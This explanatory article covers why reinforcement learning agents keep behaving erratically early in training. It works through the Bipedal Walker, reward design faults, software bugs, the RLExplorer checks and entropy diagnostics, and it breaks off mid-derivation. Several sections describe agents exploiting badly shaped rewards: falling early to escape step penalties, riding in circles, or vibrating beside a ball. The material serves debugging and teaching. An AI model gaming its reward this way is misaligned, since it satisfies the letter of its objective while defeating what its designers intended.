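# Erratic early behaviour in reinforcement learning agents as a sign of reward design faults

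## What does an agent do at the start of training, and what can go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. If an agent still acts more or less at random after a period of training, the people who wrote the reward may have designed it badly. The cause may also be a bug in the code, a poorly chosen setting, or a training run that is too short.

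### The two-legged walker

Bipedal Walker, a simulated robot with a motor at each hip and knee, is small enough to serve as the example throughout. Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, the simulator's reference page, describes the set-up. At every time step the agent receives 24 numbers, which cover the body's motion, the joints' positions and speeds, each leg's contact with the ground, and ten laser readings of the distance to the terrain. It outputs four numbers between −1 and 1, one motor speed per joint. An attempt, called an episode, begins with the robot standing at the left end of a slightly uneven track and ends when the body touches the ground, the robot passes the right end, or time runs out. To solve the task, the agent must score 300 points within 1,600 steps.

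The score is the sum of four reward terms, separately written parts that the simulator adds together at each step:

$$r = r_{\text{forward}} + r_{\text{fall}} + r_{\text{effort}} + r_{\text{head}}$$

The agent earns points for forward progress, 300 or more for the whole track. It loses 100 for a fall and a small amount for turning the motors. The Farama Foundation's reference page mentions only these three terms. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) breaks the simulator's reward into its parts and identifies a fourth, which discourages movement of the robot's head. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a version of the walker with stumps on the track, describes a similar term as a reward for keeping the hull stable. Under either description, a steadier robot scores higher. The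 simulator returns only the total reward by default, so someone relying on the reference page and the ordinary training log would have no reason to suspect a fourth term.

### Policy, return and value

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. In the walker it is a neural network. MacGlashan and colleagues had theirs produce a mean and a spread for each of the four motors, drew a random value from the corresponding bell curve, and squeezed the draw into the range from −1 to 1. Policy entropy measures how random such a choice is. With a finite set of actions it is

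$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. For the walker's continuous motor speeds an analogous measure grows with the spread of the bell curves. Randomness has a use here: it makes the agent try actions other than those that currently look best, which is what the field calls exploration. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, among them the network's starting weights and the draws of actions. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how far results vary by chance.

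What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step $t$ onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

MacGlashan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. A walker that covers the track in exactly 1,600 steps earns about 0.19 points of progress per step, and the discounted sum would be only about 19 points even if it continued at that pace forever. A fall 50 steps ahead counts for about minus 60 points. Progress over the whole track is worth three times the penalty for a fall in the undiscounted score, but a fall in the near future outweighs steady progress at that pace in the discounted return, which is what the agent maximises.

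The value function is the agent's estimate of its expected return. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in that state and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state.

### How the policy improves

Many algorithms adjust the policy by a rule known as the policy gradient. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy they define. The direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest is

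$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\; A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

(In the exact discounted version, each term in the sum is also multiplied by $\gamma^t$, which most programs leave out.) The first part, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action just taken more likely. The advantage multiplies it. If the action did better than average, the weights move in that direction and the agent chooses the action more often in similar states; if it did worse, they move in the opposite direction and the agent chooses it less often.

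The case of a single decision, where $J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)$, shows where the formula comes from. The gradient is $\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a)\,Q(a)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, this sum is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the agent can estimate it from its own experience. Subtracting $V$ from $Q$ leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one and the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is therefore zero. But the subtraction reduces noise. Suppose two actions are equally likely and lead to returns of 10 and 12. Without a baseline, an agent that samples only the first action will make it more likely, although it is the worse one. With a baseline of 11, the advantages are −1 and +1, so sampling the first action makes it less likely and sampling the second makes it more likely.

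The average policy update depends only on differences in return between actions. If every action leads to the same return, all advantages are zero, the average update is zero, and a policy that starts out random stays roughly random.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, trains a neural network to estimate $Q$. It picks a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. It computes its learning targets from a second copy of the network, the target network, which it updates only occasionally. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a value function together. MacGlashan and colleagues used one such method, soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for policy entropy to the reward to keep the policy from settling on a narrow range of actions too soon.

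### Why the first attempts look random

Before training, the weights of a robot's policy network are small random numbers, so its output hardly depends on what the robot senses. The mean motor speeds are near zero and the spread around them is wide, so noise determines most of the robot's movement. The joints jerk, and the robot topples or shuffles in place. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) treats mostly random behaviour and widely fluctuating rewards as normal early in training; the warning sign is that the randomness does not decline.

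An observer should also check whether the agent is collecting experience or being tested, because a robot that jitters during collection may walk tolerably in a test. MacGlashan and colleagues drew actions at random while collecting experience, but every 1,000 updates they tested the policy for ten episodes using the mean action, without noise.

The agent's random early behaviour affects what it learns later because the agent produces its own training data. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, however badly it starts, whereas the walker learns from whatever its current policy makes happen. As Bouchoucha and colleagues point out, an agent that explores badly will later meet states it has never seen, and as it improves it reaches new parts of the environment and may have to revise its earlier estimates. Suppose a programmer has entered the penalty for falling with the wrong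 sign, so that a fall earns 100 points. Early walkers fall by accident, and the update reinforces whatever came before the fall. Episodes get shorter, and soon the data contain no strides and little but the first moments of each attempt. The robot then looks as though it has never learned to stand.

The mix of experience in the training data can disrupt learning even when the reward is sound. MacGlashan and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using a version of soft actor-critic that learns a separate value function for each reward term. Ant seldom fails, even with an untrained policy, so the stored experience contained few episodes that ended in failure. The value functions predicted those rare endings badly, and the large errors destabilised learning. Performance improved when the researchers removed the endings.

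### The rival causes

Three kinds of fault in the reward, together called reward design faults, can cause random behaviour to continue. The first is reward misspecification, in which the written reward gives its highest return to behaviour the designer does not want. If the effort cost were large enough, for example, the walker would score best by hardly moving. The second is a weak learning signal, in which the reward may favour the right behaviour but the agent's early experience contains too little information to find it. A walker that earned points only at the far end of the track would have this problem, since random jerking never gets there. The third is an error in the code that computes the reward, such as the flipped sign above.

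Another possible cause is a poor choice of hyperparameters, such as the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The learning rate sets the size of each change, so the policy barely changes if the rate is far too small and changes erratically if it is far too large. The learning code or the environment may also contain a bug, or the agent's observations may omit something it needs. MacGlashan and colleagues found an example in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulator that waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. The observations stay constant during the wait, so the agent could not tell how soon the reward would come. An agent may also settle on poor behaviour because it never tried better-rewarded behaviour, or tried it too rarely, which is called exploration failure. Finally, the only problem may be that the agent has not trained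 for long enough.

These labels overlap in practice. In the harder version of the walker, with ladders, stumps and pits, a random policy falls far more often than it walks forward, and MacGlashan and colleagues observed that the penalty for falling can lead the agent to stand still. This could be described as an imbalance between reward terms or as an exploration failure. The agent may also just need more training, since their agents eventually learned good policies in this environment without further tuning. Standing still is not random behaviour, but it produces an equally flat progress chart.

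### Faults in the software

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) catalogued software faults in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, using 329 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 432 resolved issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. They set aside ordinary programming errors and relied on earlier research for faults common to all neural networks. That left 27 faults specific to reinforcement learning, which they sorted into eleven types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had met, how serious each was and how hard it was to fix.

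| Category | Fault | Had met it | Called it major and hard to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Failing to advance the simulator to its next state | 37% | 5% |
| | Missing or misreading the end of an episode | 58% | 5% |
| | Failing to reset or close the environment | 63% | 0% |
| Exploring | No exploration | 89% | 63% |
| | Poor exploration rate | 89% | 42% |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule, including a poor learning rate | 89% | 32% |
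| | Poor update frequency | 84% | 37% |
| | Updating the wrong network, or none | 84% | 37% |
| | Wrong calculation of gradients | 68% | 16% |
| Output layer | Wrong kind of output for the task | 47% | 5% |
| | Wrong activation function on the output | 58% | 0% |

The walker illustrates the last row. An activation function sets the range of a network's output, so one that yields only values between 0 and 1 would let each motor turn in only one direction.

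Of the 210 people invited, 19 responded, so each accounts for about five percentage points and small differences in the table mean little. The prominence of exploration is harder to dismiss, and a case from the forum shows why exploration is troublesome. A developer who had trained a DQN to balance a pole on a moving cart complained that the reward stayed low. The reward design was fine, but the program always took the action with the highest estimated value and never a random one. The accepted answer added random actions with a probability that starts at one and halves every 30 episodes.

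The catalogue does not show how often the reward is to blame for erratic early behaviour, because it does not count reward design faults. Its eleven fault types are other possible causes. Three respondents remarked that it left out problems in defining the task, including the reward function, and Nikanjam and colleagues replied that these are not directly faults of the program.

### The same behaviour and no error message

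A program with any of these faults will usually run to the end, because any number is a valid reward. Bouchoucha and colleagues note that faulty systems often behave unexpectedly without a crash or an error message. The training loss, the measure of error that engineers watch in other kinds of machine learning, is a poor substitute for such a message, because in reinforcement learning its trend may not follow the agent's performance. Most experiments also need several random seeds before anyone can draw a conclusion, and one respondent to Nikanjam and colleagues observed that a run can turn out badly through bad luck alone.

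Four walking agents could all still be jerking their joints until they fall, each for a different reason. The first has a coding error that makes the reward zero at every step. The second has a learning rate a thousand times too small. The third is missing the line of code that updates the policy network, and the fourth has trained for only fifty episodes. The first agent's log would show a return of exactly zero, but the other three would produce much the same low, noisy return curve.

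## How much randomness is normal in early training?

According to PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, the troubleshooting guide for the TorchRL library, a policy network without prior knowledge should act almost at random at first. In the guide, the warning sign is policy entropy that drops very quickly, because the agent has then settled on some actions before trying the others.

Persistent randomness is harder to judge because every healthy run begins with random behaviour. An engineer has to know how a healthy run usually develops and be able to measure whether the agent's behaviour has changed since the start of training.

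### The usual course of entropy and return

With $n$ possible actions, entropy starts near $\log n$, which is 1.39 for four actions. For a motor speed drawn from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, the corresponding measure is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2).$$

Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide to another widely used library, gives 1 as the usual initial standard deviation ($\sigma$). Each of the walker's four motors then contributes 1.42 to the entropy, so the logged value should start near 5.7. A much lower starting value suggests an initialisation fault. Entropy becomes negative once $\sigma$ falls below 0.24, so a negative value later in the run is not in itself a sign of a fault.

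In a deep Q-network, epsilon directly sets how random the agent's actions are. The average reward should rise as epsilon falls and the agent relies more on its learned policy. If the reward stays low, *inspect your DQN training* (2025) treats this as evidence of a mistake in the set-up and recommends adjusting the learning rate first.

In a healthy run, entropy declines as the agent learns which actions lead to reward, and the return rises from the level of random behaviour. Bouchoucha and colleagues expect the standard deviation of returns across episodes to be high and unsteady at first and to shrink later. The walker may not follow this pattern. If every early attempt ends in a quick fall, each scores about −100 and the standard deviation is small. It grows once some attempts succeed, reaching 175 if half the attempts score −100 and half score 250. For this robot, a growing standard deviation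 could be an early sign of learning.

### Stagnation, drops, rises and oscillation

If entropy stays at its starting level, the updates are not making the policy more selective. Bouchoucha and colleagues attribute prolonged stagnation to wrongly computed learning targets or gradients. Small rewards can have the same effect in methods such as soft actor-critic, which also reward the agent for entropy. Halving the spread of the commands to the walker's four motors lowers entropy by 2.8. If the program multiplies entropy by 0.2 before adding it to the reward, the agent loses 0.55 points per step from this change, nearly three times the 0.19 points it gets for steady progress along the track. When entropy converges too slowly or too quickly, PyTorch recommends changing the weight of the entropy bonus or the size of the rewards.

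A sudden drop in entropy may be harmless if the return rises with it. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained language-model agents to carry out research, uses this comparison to distinguish convergence from collapse. In a collapse, entropy drops sharply while the reward is still below the level the agent could eventually reach. A walker that learns to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling would show the same low entropy and flat return. PyTorch attributes abrupt steps in the entropy curve to the choice of observations or actions, the learning rate, the size of the gradients or a bug.

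A sudden drop in return may come from the algorithm. Stable-Baselines3 describes huge drops in performance during training as a general limitation of reinforcement learning, most common in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reduces the problem by avoiding overly large policy updates.

Rising entropy alone does not show whether training is failing. *Reinforcement learning for adaptive interior point methods in convex quadratic programming* (2025), which trained an agent to control a mathematical solver, reports a successful run in which entropy first rose and later settled at a fairly high level. In a failed run from *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trained coding agents, entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230 while the average reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. The return distinguishes the successful run from the failed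 one. Bouchoucha and colleagues attribute both drops and unexpected rises in entropy to a policy that pursues immediate reward and has stopped exploring, but this explains a drop much better than a rise.

They link severe oscillation in entropy to a learning rate that is too high, and they link a poor exploration rate to a spread of returns that fails to settle. They concede that several causes can produce the same symptom, so an engineer can use these readings to decide where to look first.

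### Comparing the agent with a random policy

An engineer can measure how erratic an agent is by comparing its return with that of a policy that ignores its observations and draws every action at random. The comparison needs several seeds. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation recommends testing each agent in a separate environment, without exploration noise, and averaging its return over 5 to 20 episodes.

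Suppose a random policy averages −100 on the walker over 1,000 episodes, enough to make the error in that figure negligible. An engineer trains five agents with different seeds for 200 episodes each. Their average test returns are −95, −102, −60, −110 and −88. The mean is −91, nine points better than random, and the standard deviation between seeds is 19.2. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is

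$$9 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{19.2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 9 \pm 24,$$

or −15 to 33 points. (The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution for five seeds.) The agents may have learned nothing, or they may have gained up to 33 points, which is 8% of the 400 points between random behaviour and a solved task. After 600 episodes the same five agents score −40, −55, −20, −70 and −45. The improvement is now 54 points, with an interval of 31 to 77, so they have begun to learn even if they still fall over in every attempt.

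Twenty seeds with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval, giving a margin of 9 points instead of 24. More test episodes per agent would help less if most of the variation lies between seeds, which was the case in the experiments in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021).

An untrained walker tested without noise outputs motor speeds near zero, so it moves much less than a policy that draws random speeds, and its return may differ. Using both as baselines shows how much of the apparent improvement comes only from switching off the noise.

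The random policy must also run through the same reward code as the agent. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) set every reward to zero while training on Pendulum, a task in which an agent must swing a rod upright. The training log showed a return of 0, the best possible score on that task, but the trained policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639 when tested with the correct reward. A walker with the same fault would log 0 and appear to beat a random-policy baseline of −100. If the engineer ran the random policy through the faulty code, it would also score exactly 0, making the fault obvious.

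### Runs that start late or never start

An average score can hide failed runs. Bjorck and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, with 40 seeds per task and 1,000 episodes per run. In one task, a two-legged walker learned from camera images. Several walkers had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of these never did, while the rest varied relatively little. In a smaller set of ten walker runs, the mean score was 769 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 350. Plotting each seed separately shows whether such figures come from ten mediocre agents or from a few complete failures.

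Unlucky starting weights did not explain the failures. Bjorck and colleagues trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and initial random experience but differed in all later random choices, and the scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. The failed walkers they examined all had motor commands that stayed close to −1 or 1 throughout training. The network passed its outputs through the tanh function, which is nearly flat at those extremes, so the gradients were close to zero and the policy hardly changed. All the runs seemed to start in this state, but most got out of it.

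A robot in this state may appear to thrash at random while its policy is pushing the motors to their limits. Entropy alone may not reveal whether a policy responds to what the robot senses. Mutual information between states and actions measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. It is zero for any policy that ignores the state, whether the actions are random or constant. *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence In Reinforcement Learning* reports that this measure rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits during successful learning in a robotic control task.

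Bjorck and colleagues also replaced a growing share of a trained walker's actions with random ones, and its reward declined gradually. A score no better than random actions would earn on that task therefore indicates that the policy is far from good, rather than a good one ruined by a few wrong moves.

### RLExplorer's automatic checks

Bouchoucha and colleagues built RLExplorer to automate this kind of monitoring. The program attaches to a training run, records rewards, actions and network weights, and issues warnings with likely causes. It runs some checks only in the first or last fifth of the planned episodes and others throughout. The researchers set its default thresholds by trial and error and with advice from experts, and users can change them. These are the main checks on rewards, randomness and the environment:

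| What RLExplorer examines | When | Condition for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of returns | First 20% of episodes | Deviates from a fitted straight line by less than 0.1 (root mean square) |
| Spread of returns | Last 20% | Fitted slope exceeds 0.25 |
| Return | Last 20% | Agent is stuck at a low value |
| Policy entropy | First 20% | Fitted slope exceeds 0.1 |
| Policy entropy | Last 20% | Rate of change is too fast (second derivative above 0.22) |
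| Environment under random actions | Early | Infinite or undefined numbers, unnormalised rewards, or random episodes that easily reach the maximum reward |
| Observations | Early | Values outside −10 to 10 |
| Repeated actions | Throughout | More than ten identical actions within an episode or between successive action sequences |

RLExplorer also tests how far the policy moves between updates and whether the network's gradients and losses behave normally.

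The first check in the table, from RLExplorer, warns when the spread of returns stops fluctuating, rather than when rewards are erratic. An agent that receives zero reward at every step would trigger it because its returns have no spread. A walker whose learning rate is a thousand times too small would probably pass, because it keeps acting at random and its returns keep fluctuating.

The check for stagnating entropy should catch that second walker, but its published threshold is unusable. Bouchoucha and colleagues print the same condition, a fitted slope above 0.1, for both rising and stagnating entropy. A flat curve has a slope near zero, so this condition would miss it. This may be a misprint, so anyone applying the check should look at the program's code.

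The threshold of 0.1 for the spread of returns also depends on the scale of the reward. If a programmer divided all the walker's rewards by 1,000, the same early attempts would have a spread 1,000 times smaller, which could fall below the threshold and trigger a warning. The 20% cut-off depends on the planned length of the run, so episode 150 comes before it in a run of 1,000 episodes but after it in a run of 160. In the experiments of Bjorck and colleagues, a few walkers that had made no progress by the halfway point still learned later, so an engineer who stopped every flat run at 20% would have discarded them.

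The tests with random actions, run before training, can expose a broken simulator or a task that requires no learning. To detect the opposite problem, a task that random behaviour never solves, someone needs to watch the random policy. *DeepRLHacks* (williamFalcon, 2017), a set of notes on a 2017 lecture by the researcher John Schulman, records the rule of thumb that if a random policy never does the right thing, reinforcement learning probably will not either.

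### How well RLExplorer diagnoses faults

Bouchoucha and colleagues first tested RLExplorer on real programs. They searched Stack Overflow for questions that had an accepted answer and included code, found 426, and kept the 11 whose faults they could reproduce. These contained 12 faults, and RLExplorer's diagnosis matched the accepted answer for 10 (83%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 95%.

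Four of the faults concerned exploration, such as an epsilon that fell too fast. Two involved a target network updated too rarely, and two involved mishandling the end of an episode. The rest were a discount factor of 1, a missing store of past experience, a missing activation function and a miscomputed discounted reward. None was a badly designed reward. RLExplorer did not detect the missing activation function or the miscomputed discounted reward. It does not check how a program calculates discounted rewards, because several formulas are valid. It did warn that the agent's uncertainty was not falling and that its final rewards were far from the maximum, so an engineer would have known that something was wrong, but not what.

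Nine of the eleven programs balanced a pole on a cart, a task where it is easy to beat a random agent, according to Stable-Baselines3. Ten used a deep Q-network or a close variant, and the eleventh contained the miscomputed reward. The results may not carry over to a robot with several competing reward terms. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), which studied deep learning more generally, found that some features that helped detect mismatches between training and validation were much less useful on programs outside the training set.

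The rate of false alarms is also unknown. RLExplorer sometimes issued warnings that the forum answers did not mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues examined these by hand and judged them relevant to the main fault, but did not systematically analyse false positives.

Their second test involved 15 developers and a pole-balancing program with five inserted faults: poor initial values for the network's weights, poor initial values for its biases, choosing actions with the target network, never updating that network, and reducing epsilon too fast. The researchers marked the locations of the faults. Each developer had 15 minutes to diagnose them without help and then 10 minutes with RLExplorer. The developers found an average of 0.87 faults without the tool and 3.13 with it. Six found none without it.

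This difference probably overstates RLExplorer's benefit, because every developer used the tool second, after a quarter of an hour with the same code, and no comparison group continued without it. Still, the average number of faults found rose from less than one to more than three in a shorter period, which is hard to attribute to familiarity alone. All five faults were in the learning code or its settings, so the study did not test whether RLExplorer helps developers find faults in the reward.

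### Later tests with inserted faults

Gou and Lu came closer to testing reward faults. On four simulated control tasks, they altered the observations, actions, rewards or episode endings that passed between the simulator and the learning program, then checked whether the learning curve revealed the fault. The faults ranged from a single wrong value in a run to every value being wrong. When a fault affected no more than 10% of the values, checking whether return had improved by a required minimum caught at most one run in ten on any task. When every value was wrong, the same check caught between 33% and 48% of runs.

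Comparing each run with ten fault-free seeds did little better, catching at most 21% of the runs in which only some values were wrong. Changing the seed affected the final return about as much as a single wrong value did, or more, so the faults were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Most of the missed faults did little damage. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. A return curve can therefore show that an agent is failing to learn, but a normal curve is weak evidence that the reward reaches the agent correctly. Gou and Lu caught every such fault in the 585 faulty runs where they compared the simulator's records with the learning program's, step by step. However, their reward faults were transmission errors. The same comparison would not detect a badly designed reward, because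 the two sets of records would match.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a test that could include design faults. An experimenter inserts a fault into the training code or the environment and gives a coding agent one method for explaining the learner's behaviour. The coding agent then tries to fix the fault, and the score, from 0 to 1, is how well the repaired learner performs the task. A warning therefore counts only if it helps to fix the fault, whereas RLExplorer was credited for naming it.

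## How can a faulty reward keep an agent from learning?

A reward can block learning without favouring the wrong behaviour. In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) names two consequences of a badly specified reward: unwanted behaviour and inefficient learning. Learning stalls if the returns in the agent's early experience don't differ between actions, or if noise hides the differences. If the differences are clear but favour the wrong actions, the agent may quickly learn unwanted behaviour, such as a robot standing still or throwing itself to the ground.

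### Rewards that random behaviour almost never earns

Rewards are sparse when few states and actions lead to a non-zero reward, as the University of Queensland's online textbook defines the term. Suppose a walker earned one point for reaching the end of the track and nothing otherwise, and suppose random jerking got it there once in 1,000 episodes. If the agent updates its policy after every 100 episodes, the chance that a batch contains at least one success is

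$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095.$$

About nine in ten updates would therefore contain only zeros. The agent would need about 3,000 episodes, or 30 batches, for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even when the agent succeeds, it learns little. With the batch average of 0.01 as a baseline, the successful episode has an advantage of 0.99 and each of the 99 failures has an advantage of −0.01. The update makes every action in the successful episode more likely, including stumbles that had nothing to do with the result. PyTorch notes that assigning credit becomes harder as the delay between an action and its reward grows.

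Sparsity also gets worse quickly as a task gains steps. If success requires three things that a random agent does one time in ten, the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A fourth such requirement reduces this to once in 10,000, and the chance of a success in a batch falls to 1%. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes how Laud and DeJong measured the problem by the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the whole environment.

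In the logs, the return stays at exactly zero apart from rare spikes, and entropy stays near its starting level. The robot still moves as it did on the first day. A penalty of one point per step causes the same problem if every episode runs to a fixed time limit, because all failures then have equal returns. It also occurs in language model training when every answer in a group receives the same reward.

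### A large term that hides a small one

Suppose a reward has two independent terms, with standard deviations of 100 and 1. The variances of independent terms add, so the first term accounts for 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%, of the reward's variance. The effect on learning depends on whether the agent can influence that term.

If it cannot, the larger term is noise. Suppose one action is better than another by one point on the smaller term. If the agent tries each action $n$ times, the standard error of the difference in average reward is about $100\sqrt{2/n}$. The agent needs 80,000 trials of each action before the one-point difference is twice the standard error, and until then it looks untrained. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 100, eight trials of each would be enough. A value function can remove the predictable part of the noise, but even one that explained 99%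 of the variance would leave a standard deviation of 10, and the agent would still need 800 trials of each action.

If the agent can influence the larger reward term, it learns that term first and may ignore the other. According to PyTorch, an agent may also favour whichever term is easier to improve, and so settle on behaviour that no small change improves. In the walker, random motor movements incur the effort penalty every time but produce little progress on average. Using the motors less raises the reward immediately, whereas walking raises it only once the legs work together. An agent that learns the easy part first will stand still, and the penalty for falling can also encourage this. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that rewards added without careful tuning can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants and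 even cause erratic performance.

Large rewards also make the value function harder to train. A steady reward of 100 per step has a discounted sum of 10,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, while an untrained network's estimates start near zero. The squared error is then 100 million, and the gradients may be large enough to disrupt the rest of the network. The value loss would be very high, and separate plots of each reward term would show one improving while the other stayed flat, a difference that a plot of total reward would hide.

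### Rewards that make an early end attractive

Designers often charge a small cost per time step to make the agent hurry. At −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, surviving for 200 steps has a discounted value of

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{199} 0.99^k = -\frac{1 - 0.99^{200}}{1 - 0.99} \approx -86.6.$$

An immediate fall that costs 10 points also ends all further costs, so falling is better by 76.6 points.

A bonus for reaching the goal may not solve the problem. With a bonus of 50, an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps has a return of about +23, so it should not fall. An agent that needs 200 steps has a return of about −80, because discounting shrinks the bonus to 7 points, so it gets a higher return by falling. Reaching the goal quickly earns the highest return, but an agent early in training may learn to fall before it is fast enough to benefit from reaching the goal.

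The return curve can make this look like success. Suppose a walking robot that acts randomly falls after 50 steps. Its return is −60, from 50 points of step penalties and 10 for the fall. Once it learns to fall after five steps, its return rises to −15, but its episodes are a tenth as long. On video, it may look as helpless as an untrained robot, though it now falls in much the same way every time.

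Positive rewards have the opposite effect. At +1 per step, surviving for 200 steps is worth 86.6 points, so an agent that ended the episode early by reaching a goal worth 10 would lose most of its return. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured both effects in agents that learned from examples of expert behaviour. Their rewards came from a network trained to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. When all the rewards were positive, the agents failed to learn any of the tasks and every episode ran to the time limit. All-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could also end in other ways, all-negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards of mixed sign.

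Poor learning did not cause these agents' behaviour. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which seek termination if rewards are negative and avoid it if rewards are positive. The mathematics assigns a value of zero to everything after termination, which is higher than any negative total.

*DERAIL* (2020) offers a small test for this bias in algorithms that learn their reward from examples. The environment has three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so a sound algorithm should keep alternating in the first version and end the episode in the second. An algorithm biased towards either ending or prolonging episodes does well only in the version that favours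 its bias.

Reward normalisation can introduce the same fault into a sound reward. PyTorch recommends standardising rewards using their running mean and standard deviation. Suppose a clumsy walker earns 0.05 points per step while the average over its recent experience is 0.10. Subtracting the mean gives each clumsy step a reward of -0.05. If the task has no separate penalty for falling, the clumsy walker now scores higher by falling than by continuing to walk. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation is harmless here because it doesn't change the sign of any reward.

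### Actions that the agent gives up too soon

An agent can also stop using an action that it will need later. PyTorch gives the example of an action that submits finished work. Suppose a correct submission earns 100 points, a wrong one costs 10, and an untrained agent's work is correct 1% of the time. Submitting has an expected reward of

$$0.01 \times 100 - 0.99 \times 10 = -8.9,$$

while not submitting earns zero. The agent learns not to submit. Later its work might be correct half the time, and submitting would then be worth 45 points on average, but an agent that no longer submits cannot discover this.

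Submitting breaks even when one in eleven submissions succeeds. Below that rate, the update correctly discourages submission, given the agent's poor performance at the time. The reward and the exploration are therefore both partly at fault, and either a smaller penalty or more exploration might fix the problem. The agent looks frozen or keeps working without ever finishing. In the logs, the frequency of one action drops to almost zero early in training and stays there.

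### Progress bonuses and endless loops

Reward shaping adds rewards to those of the task itself in order to guide the agent. It is the usual remedy for sparse rewards, but it can create a new fault. Suppose an agent earns +1 for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for a step away from it. It can step forward and back for as long as the episode lasts, earning one point every second step. If the episode has no time limit, this is worth

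$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.99^{2k} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50,$$

which is five times as much as a goal worth 10 points.

The discount factor determines whether the loop is more attractive than the goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same loop is worth only 5.3 points, and an agent one step from the goal should take the goal. The loop and the goal are worth the same at $\gamma \approx 0.95$. An engineer who raises $\gamma$ to help the agent with delayed rewards can therefore cause a previously harmless bonus to keep the agent looping instead of reaching the goal.

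Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent received a reward for approaching the goal and no penalty for moving away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It had learned to balance and steer, so its behaviour would not have looked random to an observer.

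Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that earns extra reward each time it touches the ball, which can add up to more than the reward for scoring. The agent then "vibrates" beside the ball and never tries to score. On video, this tight, rapid loop could pass for random motor noise, but the logs would show a rising reward for touching the ball, low policy entropy and no goals.

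### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to rule out such loops. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

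The agent now loses what it gained by approaching the goal if it steps away again. If a forward step raises the potential from 0 to 3, the agent gains $0.99 \times 3 = 2.97$. When it steps back, it loses 3 points, but discounting reduces that loss to 2.97 because it comes one step later, so the agent gains nothing from the loop.

The same cancellation occurs along any path. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards over $T$ steps gives

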